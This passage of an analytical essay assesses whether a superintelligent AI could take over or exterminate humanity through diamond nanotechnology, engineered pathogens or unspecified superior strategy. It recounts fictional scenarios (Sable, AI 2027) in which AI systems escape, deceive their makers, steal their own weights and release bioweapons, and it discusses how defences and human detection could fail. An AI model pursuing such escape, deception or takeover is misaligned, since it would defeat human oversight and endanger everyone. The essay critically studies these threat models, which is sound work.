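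titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they are possible at all. Dates in this field have a poor record (Yudkowsky himself said in 1999 that he expected nanotechnology by 2010), but little has happened since to make this one look too gloomy. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* came out in 2025, and its three reports carry original dates of 2008, 2009 and 2010. Protein design has moved much faster. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and Yudkowsky's story does begin with designed proteins. Nobody has shown how to get from those proteins to diamond.

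### Wet machines and dry machines

The best-known debate about Drexler's proposal was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine controlling every atom around a reaction would need many tiny fingers, which would be too fat to fit because they would themselves be made of atoms. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

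Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring two reactive molecules together at a chosen spot and let them react by ordinary chemistry. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, already do something like this without fingers. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley argued that anything like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce the hard materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that he meant dry machines, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

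Drexler was right that the fat-fingers objection was aimed at a design that wasn't his. Stickiness is a real difficulty, though, and the germanium tip kept its cargo in four runs out of five. Moriarty had the same trouble in the laboratory, where he lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. Smalley was wrong to treat stickiness as proof of impossibility, since the Osaka group got an atom off a tip.

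The pseudonymous blogger bhauth, who writes about chemistry and engineering, extends Smalley's point about water, arguing that a free-living machine would face problems whether its interior was wet or dry. In a wet machine, as in a cell, molecules shake violently at room temperature, so a rigid arm can't place anything reliably. The machine would have to rely on flexible enzymes that grip their targets, which living things already have. A dry machine would need very reactive ingredients and a high vacuum to make diamond, but a microscopic machine has to take in raw materials constantly, and each intake lets in stray gas. Small dry parts also tend to stick together. bhauth knows of no way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures, and asks how a machine with a diamond shell would open up to divide.

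One critic objected that bhauth changes one feature of a cell at a time and shows that each change fails, although a designer could change several at once. For example, a dry machine could run on electricity and wouldn't need the energy-carrying molecules that bhauth assumes. The critic also suggested using living cells to multiply quickly and dry machines to make special products. These points seem right, and they make the nanofactory defensible, since it can sit in a sealed box with a large pump. They offer less support for diamondoid bacteria, which have to combine both sets of advantages in one tiny body.

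Defenders of the example often point out, as Yudkowsky and Soares do with algae, that living cells prove molecular machines are possible. A bacterium can copy itself in as little as 20 minutes, so self-copying microscopic machinery clearly doesn't violate physics. But cells are wet and soft, and they make their parts by folding long chains, so they are evidence for more machines of that sort. To argue from cells to a machine that outperforms all of them, Yudkowsky needs to explain why evolution missed something better.

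### Diamond, flesh and sunlight

Yudkowsky argues that evolution can only reach designs through small changes, each of which must be useful at the time. An engineer can make three changes at once, and so can reach designs that evolution can't. To illustrate the room for improvement, he says that the molecules of flesh are held together at their weakest joints by something like static cling, while strong bonds run all the way through a diamond, so machines made of diamond could tear cells apart.

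titotal objected that this gives lay readers a false picture of biology. The backbone of a protein consists of strong bonds of the same general kind as those in diamond, and the weaker forces only keep the chain folded. Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about the weakest joints, and that a fuller account would add nothing to an explanation of why people would die. On the chemistry titotal has the better of this exchange, and Yudkowsky conceded separately that static cling doesn't explain why bone is weaker than diamond.

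bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* gives the detailed rebuttal. The strength of a material large enough to hold depends mostly on its flaws and on how cracks spread, much less on its individual bonds. Diamond films a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at tensions of 230 to 410 megapascals, no stronger than many ordinary steels. Spider silk can be stronger than steel for its volume. Yudkowsky had written that he saw little reason to think enzymes for making diamond would be physically difficult. bhauth calls this very wrong, because each carbon atom inside a diamond bonds to four others, and attaching the fourth requires a kind of reactive intermediate that enzymes can't stabilise. A biochemist who at first doubted this argument came to agree that making diamond with enzymes would be very hard, though he could still imagine a few routes.

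This damages Yudkowsky's authority on materials more than it damages his scenario. Several readers noted that flaws matter less at very small scales, where a designer who placed every atom could leave them out. Others didn't see why strength mattered so much, since a bacterium with no diamond in it can kill a person. The point about enzymes weakens the scenario more, because Yudkowsky's AI starts with proteins and ends with diamond. It therefore has to move from wet chemistry to dry at some stage, and chemists find that step the least convincing.

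Another reader of titotal's post tried to rule out the scenario on grounds of energy. Turning a mole of carbon dioxide into diamond takes about 390 kilojoules (a mole is a standard count of molecules, in this case 44 grams of gas). The reader assumed that the atmosphere contains 10²⁰ moles of it and that the Earth receives 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and concluded that converting even 1% of the gas would take thousands of years. The conclusion doesn't follow from those numbers, which give about 45 days:

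10¹⁸ mol × 390,000 J/mol ÷ 10¹⁷ W ≈ 3.9 million seconds.

The first number is also about a thousand times too high. The atmosphere holds some 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or a little under 10¹⁷ moles, so the answer falls to about an hour. No swarm could use all the sunlight, but if machines covered 1% of the Earth and stored 1% of the light that fell on them, the job would take about 15 months and yield roughly 1.5 tonnes of diamond for every person alive. Energy might still limit how fast one machine could copy itself, but the total supply of sunlight is too large to protect anyone.

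### Can thinking replace experiments?

Most of titotal's evidence concerns what human researchers have managed, and several readers replied that this hardly bears on a superintelligence. A few dozen people worked on diamond mechanosynthesis, mostly in their spare time, so their failure to finish is very weak evidence about the limits of intelligence. But titotal had set aside the possibility of an intelligence explosion and looked mainly at the next decade, so the two sides disagree partly because they had different AIs in mind.

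titotal's answer is that research on matter doesn't speed up the way games do. A program can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute, but a single good simulation of a chemical reaction can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and then somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment went wrong.

The most forceful version of this argument came from a commenter who said he ran a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, and who therefore has good reason to hope it works. The standard method for simulating such systems, density functional theory, approximates how electrons behave. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the system makes the calculation take about 8 times as long. For some of the more accurate methods, the factor is 128. Density functional theory often gets the weak attractions between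 nearby surfaces wrong, and these matter greatly in a machine full of sliding parts. The commenter overstated the problem by saying that the method ignores these attractions altogether; researchers routinely add corrections for them. He argued that an AI that couldn't run experiments would have no way to know which of its approximations had failed. He also claimed that some of the reactions Freitas and Merkle had predicted went differently in the laboratory, but he didn't say which.

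His opponents brought up protein folding. That problem is also intractable in general, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins well because they are a special case with regularities that a program can learn. A superintelligence might likewise find a predictable part of chemistry and build everything with it, so that it would only have to predict the reactions it chose to use. But AlphaFold learned from a huge archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades. No such archive exists for tools that place atoms on diamond, and the little that people have published includes errors that readers can't always detect from the publication alone.

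Another commenter proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, spend a billion years trying to design the nanotechnology. They can run essentially no useful experiments, and they get a total of 10³⁰ computer operations. He put their chances of success at about 40%, and added that a superintelligence would be like this team but more capable.

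The founder of the nanotechnology company said absolutely not. He compared it to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, which a billion years of thought wouldn't make any easier. The comparison is unfair because nothing the guessers know determines the number of fingers, whereas known physical laws do determine the outcome of a chemical reaction. That outcome could in principle be calculated, and the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

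Computing power limits the team less than it may seem. According to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the 2006 simulations took over 100,000 hours of processor time. At a few billion operations a second, typical for a processor of that period, that is around 10¹⁸ operations. The team could run about a trillion such studies. But the team couldn't learn from a trillion approximate answers where the approximation breaks down. For that, it would have to run the more computationally demanding methods on small cases and hope that the lessons applied to large ones. The team would have a billion years to look for a way, so it might well succeed.

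His estimate rests on a more general belief that a physically possible invention has perhaps a 50% chance of being within reach of a sufficiently intelligent designer. He thinks the same team could have invented most modern technology from what people knew in 1900. This is easy to believe of aeroplanes because we already know they work, and a list of modern inventions leaves out the ideas that looked equally good in 1900 but failed. He gives less than even odds to a team with 10 trillion person-years of thinking time, so an AI that was much cleverer than any human but had only a few months should get lower odds for the same feat unless it could run experiments.

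### The four premises

Premise 1, that the method is physically possible, is more plausible for some machines than for others. A nanofactory in a sealed vacuum chamber may well be possible. No one has found a law of physics against it, and the Osaka experiment demonstrated the basic operation on silicon. But a US National Research Council committee that reviewed the idea in 2006 knew of no experimental results from which anyone could reliably predict whether it would work, and later work on diamond has not supplied them. The case for free-living diamondoid bacteria is much weaker. The published designs assume a vacuum and a supply of fuel, and bhauth's questions about leaks and reproduction have no good public answer. The invented credence of 0.9 in the earlier example would be too high for these bacteria.

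Premise 2 is that the system could work out the method with the resources it has. Most of the disagreement is about this premise, and the evidence from human research can't settle it. If the system can't run experiments, the premise still depends on an unknown shortcut through the chemistry. It becomes much more plausible if the system can run a long programme of experiments with considerably better instruments than the ones in Nottingham.

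Those experiments count against premise 3, that the system could carry out the method before anybody stopped it. The company's founder said that no existing laboratory was equipped for the work and that setting one up would take years of preparation, so an AI couldn't get the missing data just by emailing a chemist. titotal thinks people who looked for such work would have a very good chance of noticing it. A patient AI might disguise the work, but it would have to stay hidden for years while rival AI systems, some perhaps with similar plans, grew more capable. Of the first three premises, this one fits worst with Yudkowsky's story of a few mail-order molecules.

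Premise 4, that the method is enough for a takeover, is the easiest to grant because Yudkowsky describes such a capable method. But a version modest enough to fit the chemical constraints bhauth describes, such as a sealed nanofactory that needs mains electricity and deliveries of acetylene, would not be sufficient by itself, because the AI would still need somebody to run the power station.

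## Engineered pathogens as the example

An engineered disease has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to diamondoid nanotechnology. A virus can clearly copy itself and spread around the world, but it can't run a power station. The two best-known takeover stories of 2025 both feature engineered pathogens, and in both the AI makes sure it can manage without people before getting rid of them.

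### Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is a story about Sable, an AI owned by a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable on hard mathematics problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 GPUs. Sable has over a trillion thoughts in that time, and if each were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the video channel AI in Context, quotes the passage with this estimate and compares the book with the channel's film of the story.

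Scott Alexander summarises the plot in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. During the test, Sable finds a way to pass its wish to escape on to the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that version contact each other, steal the full model and run it on computers rented with stolen cryptocurrency. The escaped Sable gathers money, laboratories and human helpers, some of whom think it is their boyfriend.

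Sable needs people to maintain the data centres it runs on, so it doesn't release a disease that would kill everyone. It also puts off making itself much smarter, because it isn't sure a smarter successor would share its goals. Instead, it releases a virus that seems like a mild cold and later causes cancer. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous computing power and let AI replace the missing workers. The virus keeps mutating, so they keep needing help. Sable eventually works out how to control its successor and becomes superintelligent. It then acquires either working nanotechnology or enough automated factories and robot workers to keep itself running, whichever comes first. Humanity dies, perhaps only as a side effect of Sable's industry.

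Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario relied entirely on nanotechnology. In this scenario, nanotechnology is one of two ways to complete the takeover, and the plan doesn't depend on it.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against its makers. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The successor wins the US government's trust mostly by giving excellent advice, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say the plot would still work if the successor were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

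The United States and China then race to build weapons and robots. By the end of 2028, factories under AI management produce a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with a single new system, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their goals. To make sure it succeeds, Consensus-1 waits until the middle of 2030, then releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms until it triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

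Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. If takeover means control that humans can't reverse, it happens more than two years before anybody falls ill, and the disease only kills people who have already lost control. In the Sable story, the disease helps the AI gain control by making people dependent. Neither story has a pathogen that defeats humanity and replaces its labour in one step, as the diamondoid bacteria do in *AGI Ruin*.

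### What the writers claim for their stories

*AI 2027* claims more for its story than Yudkowsky and Soares do for theirs. It calls the story a "best guess" and aims for predictive accuracy, though it presents the story as one of many possible futures. It is less confident about the later parts. Once the AIs are more capable than the best humans, it says, forecasting them is like trying to predict the moves of a much stronger chess player. It still gives specific moves, because a story that ended with "the AI finds a way to win" would have lost much of its value.

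Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book's online *Resources for Part II* that the Sable story "isn't a prediction", and that a handful of individually plausible choices is enough to make any particular path very unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose it because it is "plausible and easy to write". They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would look absurd in fiction, so they consider their story more plausible than reality and therefore less realistic. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review critical of much of the book, confirms that they take care to say this particular scenario is not their claim.

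They also say they tried to show Sable choosing among many options that all lead to the same outcome. This makes the story a lower bound on capability, though they don't call it that, and the virus is one example of what a superintelligence could do.

AI in Context's film about Sable had to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes, so it dropped subplots and reduced several waves of disease to one. The film-makers also made Sable more like existing AIs, to show that a scaled-up version of current technology might be dangerous enough. The film's Sable reasons in words and consists of many separate copies, whereas the book's thinks in long strings of numbers and its 200,000 GPUs act as one mind. AI in Context doesn't consider the book's version unrealistic.

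That choice makes it easier to believe that somebody will build the film's Sable, especially for readers who, like Alexander, found the book's new kind of AI a contrivance. But it also makes premises 2 and 3 harder to accept, because a system more like today's has to design the same disease and win the same secret struggle.

### Physical possibility and design

Premise 1, that the method is physically possible, needs much less defense than it did for nanotechnology. Viruses are known to exist and pandemics have happened many times, so neither has to be inferred from an engineer's calculations. But past pandemics support only part of what the stories require. No known disease has spread to nearly everyone on Earth without symptoms and then killed most of them within hours, as the weapon in *AI 2027* does. Real diseases are evidence for that weapon in the same way that algae are evidence for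 diamondoid bacteria, although the gap between the real example and the imagined one is a good deal smaller. The requirements for Sable's virus are lower, since it only has to make people ill and keep them ill.

Premise 2 is that the system could work out the method with the resources it has. There is some current evidence about what AI adds here, unlike with nanotechnology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 who had help from AI models completed the series (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who didn't (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't establish that AI made no difference. Even if the AI group had done twice as well, with about ten successes against five, the gap could easily have been luck.

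The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. Developers' own assessments are more recent. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial, because a trained team can do much more with good advice than a beginner can, and the models were about a year apart.

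All of this evidence is about AI helping humans. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, one in which people use AI as a weapon and one in which they lose control of it. The trial and the threshold were designed for the first path, but people also use such evidence for the second. For example, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the web page that accompanies the film, includes in its references on how realistic the Sable story is Anthropic's explanation of why it takes biological risk from language models seriously.

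The trial is a poor test of what a superintelligence could do, whether the participants succeed or fail. A beginner who spoils a sample fails no matter how good the instructions were, and an AI with its own laboratories or hired professionals wouldn't have to rely on beginners. If everyone in the AI group had succeeded, that would have shown that the models could explain known procedures well, but it would have been little evidence of whether any system could invent a disease unlike all existing ones and correctly predict how it would behave in billions of people. Anthropic's threshold is more relevant because it concerns novel weapons, but it too is a judgement about a 2026 model assisting people.

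The trial does weigh against scenarios in which an AI needs only knowledge and an email account. If practical skill is a bottleneck, the AI has to find skilled helpers, and every extra laboratory or helper gives people another chance to notice. Sable acquires laboratories of its own, which makes premise 2 more plausible but premise 3 less so.

### Stopping the attack

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the most detailed objection to the premise that the system could act before anybody stopped it (premise 3). In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario's leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin says that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install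 sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

His argument includes some arithmetic. He suggests that cleaner indoor air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, tests that tell people at once to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out. Buterin estimates a likely reduction of 10 to 20 times and says it would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles, but measles would still spread at the low end of his range. The factor of 3 from testing is also the least reliable here, because the tests would have to recognise a pathogen nobody had seen before. To address this, Buterin points to equipment that searches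 the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences, which he says is under development.

Buterin doesn't expect people to fare well in such an attack, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already in a strong position and had a lot to lose. This might deter an AI like Consensus-1, which delays its attack to improve its chance of winning. Buterin lists three conditions for the defence to work: local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all the defences at once, and it must not have persuaded everyone that defence is unnecessary. He concedes that his points about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones.

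Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* on LessWrong, replied that nobody in the race ending is available to build these defences, because the most capable AIs are all on the same side and that side is not humanity's. They would fund many impressive safety projects but neglect the few that could stop them. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought people might notice. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask the AI for its own 50, and be suspicious if the AI missed something good. Kokotajlo doubted they would agree on what the omission meant. He compared this to the public's relationship with OpenAI, which neglects many reforms that outside experts would recommend without anybody treating this as proof of bad intent.

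Yudkowsky also raised a more general doubt, while admitting that he had not yet read Buterin's essay. If defensive AI reliably stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged? He added that even Covid-19 had not led to heavy investment in fast defences against the next pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The report, from the American research institute RAND, describes exercises in which participants discussed how the US government should prepare for advanced AI. Participants were still proposing better biological surveillance and early warning as capabilities.

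Kokotajlo's reply holds for *AI 2027* as written, where humans lost control years earlier. It gives weaker support to the general claim that a superintelligence could do this, because it assumes that no friendly rival has similar strength. He said he would feel more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had a trustworthy AI. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from his group, the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind, which the group thought was closer to how things looked at the start of 2026. That meets his first condition but leaves open whether any of the AIs is trustworthy. If none is, they might divide the world among themselves, and people would have no way to hold any of them to a bargain.

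Kokotajlo also agreed that real events would probably be much less "clean" than the ending he helped write. He said the ending was clean because it had to be short and simple, and that he could imagine a messy war, which he still expected humanity to lose.

### Killing everyone

The pathogen example is weakest on premise 4, that the method is enough for a takeover. A RAND team tested part of this premise in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to kill every human. (The Sociable's *RAND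 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this work simulations, but Vermeer describes an analysis by three people.) The team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

They decided that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all 12,000 or so. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be either, though a few hundred million tonnes of certain much stronger greenhouse gases would make all of Earth uninhabitable. They considered pathogens a plausible threat. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. To get from 8 billion people down to 4,000, a disease could spare at most one person in two million. The team still thought that somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens that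 killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is more doubtful. In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism, he questions whether any disease could be infectious enough, deadly enough and resistant enough to human countermeasures to kill everybody. He also thinks that very few people would want to cause extinction, and that those who would are unlikely to have the skill. His point about motive is important for terrorism but hardly matters for these stories, which start from an AI that wants people out of the way. The best available answer to the rest is the RAND team's judgement, since three self-described sceptics looked for a reason to rule out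 such a disease and didn't find one. That answer is only partial, because the team also expected isolated groups to survive the disease. *Extinction of the human species*, a journal article on possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone in every environment where people live. In *AI 2027*, the pathogen isn't enough to kill everyone, so drones hunt down people in bunkers and submarines.

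But extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) makes this objection using the example of Rotterdam. German bombing killed about 1,150 people there in 1940, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked over everything else. The 0.01% figure is misleadingly low, because a German army had already invaded and the Dutch knew who would govern them next. A disease comes with no army, so it can terrify people into surrender only if somebody is in a position to accept it. This is why Sable needs to be the trusted supplier of cures before its virus can help it take over. The objection is still sound, because 800,000 scattered survivors would refute a claim of extinction but would be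 unlikely to keep humans in charge.

The objection also applies to what RAND's result can prove. The team was looking for a single workable method. If all three candidates had failed, that would not have set an upper bound on what an AI could do, because an untested method might still work. Two of the three remained possibilities.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without humans. The last requirement is the hardest to meet with a disease, because the disease would kill the workers who keep the power stations and chip factories running.

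*AI 2027* fills the gap with robots. It estimates that an economy run entirely by robots could double in size in about a year. One reference point is the car industry, where a factory needs under a year to turn out cars that together weigh about as much as the factory does. But a car factory assembles parts made by thousands of other firms, and it produces cars rather than new factories. To reproduce itself, a robot economy would also have to build mines, chip plants and the factories that make chipmaking machines. The estimate could still be right, particularly with superintelligent managers, and the scenario gives the robots two years of trade with the human economy to get started. If they needed twenty years before they could manage without people, an AI that released a lethal disease after five would stop running soon after the people died.

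## Arguing without one named method

The two standard examples of takeover, diamond nanotechnology and a deadly disease, both have gaps. Chemists can't see how to get from proteins to diamond, and a disease would leave nobody to run the power stations. Some writers try to avoid such gaps by not relying on any one method. Some argue that a much smarter opponent will win even if nobody can say how. Others list so many routes that no single one has to work, and others describe a takeover that uses only things that already exist.

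### Predicting the result without the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to sell a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down, telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would come up with.

*Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on an idea he named after Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could have played equally well by making those moves. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so they couldn't predict its moves, but they could still predict that it would beat most people. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as we become more confident in a chess program's power, we become surer of the result and less sure of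 its next move.

To show that these are separate beliefs, Yudkowsky imagines a player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably stronger than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

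Applied to takeover, the reasoning has four premises:

- The AI chooses its actions better than its human opponents do.
- It is trying to beat them.
- Its superiority covers everything that could decide the contest.
- Its starting position is strong enough for better play to win.

A superintelligence by definition makes better choices than people do, and anyone arguing about capability can assume that the system is trying to win.

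The premise about coverage fails for chess engines. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The program's owner can also beat it by switching it off. The argument therefore works only for a system whose abilities extend to people, computers and power supplies.

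The premise about the starting position is the hardest to defend. Chess gives both sides the same sixteen pieces, but an AI would start without an army, on hardware its opponents own. *Vingean uncertainty* allows an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. The world isn't simple, but a complicated game can still contain positions from which no move wins.

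There are also limits to what anyone can predict, however intelligent they are. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about 5, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. A good pinball player corrects the ball's path whenever it comes near a flipper instead of foreseeing the bounces. An AI could do the same, but a plan that needs constant correction takes longer and gives people more chances to notice it.

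### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long made uneven matches fair by giving odds, where the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of intelligence against resources.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal played Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess engines, with the engine starting short of pieces. On the Elo scale of chess strength, a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten points for each one the opponent scores. titotal's rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's about 3,549, which gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding bad mistakes and swapping pieces at every opportunity, because a fixed lead matters more when fewer pieces remain. When Stockfish was missing only a rook,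 titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played another 30 before winning.

titotal was responding to the AI safety educator Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to go into the details of how the amateur would lose. titotal's answer was that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that some resource gap will always be too large for any intelligence to overcome.

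Stockfish isn't built for this kind of game, though. It assumes that its opponent will reply about as well as it would, so without a queen it rates every position as losing and has little basis for choosing moves that set traps. Several programmers, working independently of the open-source chess project Leela Chess Zero, have since adapted its engine for odds games. The adapted engines, which train against programs that imitate human players, avoid swapping pieces and keep the position complicated. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a person needs to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the engine that starts without its queen. titotal is more than 1,000 rating points below that level.

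titotal's nine wins therefore set no upper bound on what an engine can do without a queen. They only showed how well one engine did, and a different program soon did far better.

The new engines have also played some of the world's best human players. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster. Nakamura drew the match in which the engine had no queen and each player had very little time. The table gives his other two results and three more. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

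| Opponent | Engine's handicap | Human's thinking time | Engine's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nakamura, 2025 | A knight | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Its queen, for one enemy knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | A knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
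| 17 players in Jerusalem, 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |

Xiong's result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 games. Titled players played more than 400 games at the slower of the two speeds, and nobody else reached even an equal score. Benjamin, a former US champion, was 60 when he played his match, which VnExpress covered in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. The engine has improved since then. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that when the engine plays slow chess without a knight, a fair opponent would be rated about 2,600. Benjamin was rated 2,473.

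Thinking time helps the human a lot. Without a rook, the engine performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games against top grandmasters, but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Players there had more than twenty times as long to think, while the engine still played quickly. Even so, those who beat it all played almost perfectly, as measured by Stockfish.

These engines still lose when the handicap is large enough. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for many combinations of missing pieces, and notes that they probably overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting. One commenter, who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in their life, took about 40 minutes to get a win when the engine started without its bishops and knights. The commenter reasoned that an engine with very few pieces left has only a few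 possible moves, and a careful beginner can check each one.

### What the matches imply about takeover

The engine often wins from positions it would lose against perfect play. Similarly, an AI would only need a plan that beats the defence people would actually put up, not every possible defence. So the abstract argument's premise about the starting position requires less than it first appears to, and is easier to believe.

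The odds engines, however, learned how people make mistakes from a huge number of games. By December 2025 they had also played more than a million games online, and their developers could keep adjusting them. An AI planning a takeover gets no practice games against humanity, and it probably has to succeed on its first attempt. Nakamura won 2 of the 14 games in which the engine started without a rook. In chess that is a heavy defeat for him, but an AI that expected to be shut down after one failure might consider a one-in-seven chance of losing too dangerous.

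titotal lists other differences between chess and the world. Secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the imbalance in resources could be far greater than a missing queen, especially if people discover the AI early, and titotal remarks that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm". Readers objected that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. This is a fair point, since in chess both players see the whole board and know that the game has started.

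In a forum comment on how little superintelligence seems to achieve in chess, Clancy suggested that the game might be too constrained for radically new ideas, and that superintelligence could become more powerful as the range of possible strategies grows. That is plausible, but an open-ended contest also gives the weaker side more options. For example, people can cut an AI's power.

People had to play games to learn that a rook is too small a handicap against Nakamura and that all the bishops and knights are too large a handicap against a beginner, because they couldn't have worked this out from the rules. No one has played the corresponding game against a superintelligence, so the abstract argument needs some other reason to think that a good enough plan exists and that the system could find it. A witness, meaning one workable method, is such a reason, since a sound plan for taking over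 the world from a data centre shows that at least one exists.

Historical precedent is a weaker substitute. Hernán Cortés began with a small expedition and defeated the far more populous Aztec Empire by choosing when to act and allying with its discontented subjects. So someone in a weak position can still have a way to win. But smallpox helped him a great deal, and people remember successful expeditions better than failed ones.

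### Listing many routes

A disjunctive argument reaches its conclusion by several routes, any one of which is enough. Nate Soares made a well-known argument of this sort in 2022, after people told him he seemed to think of catastrophe as a narrow target. He argued that survival is the narrow target, because researchers have to make AI safe, a leading organisation has to have enough time and a workable plan, its managers have to recognise a false solution, and governments have to stay out of the way. He put the chance of disaster within our lifetimes at over 90%.

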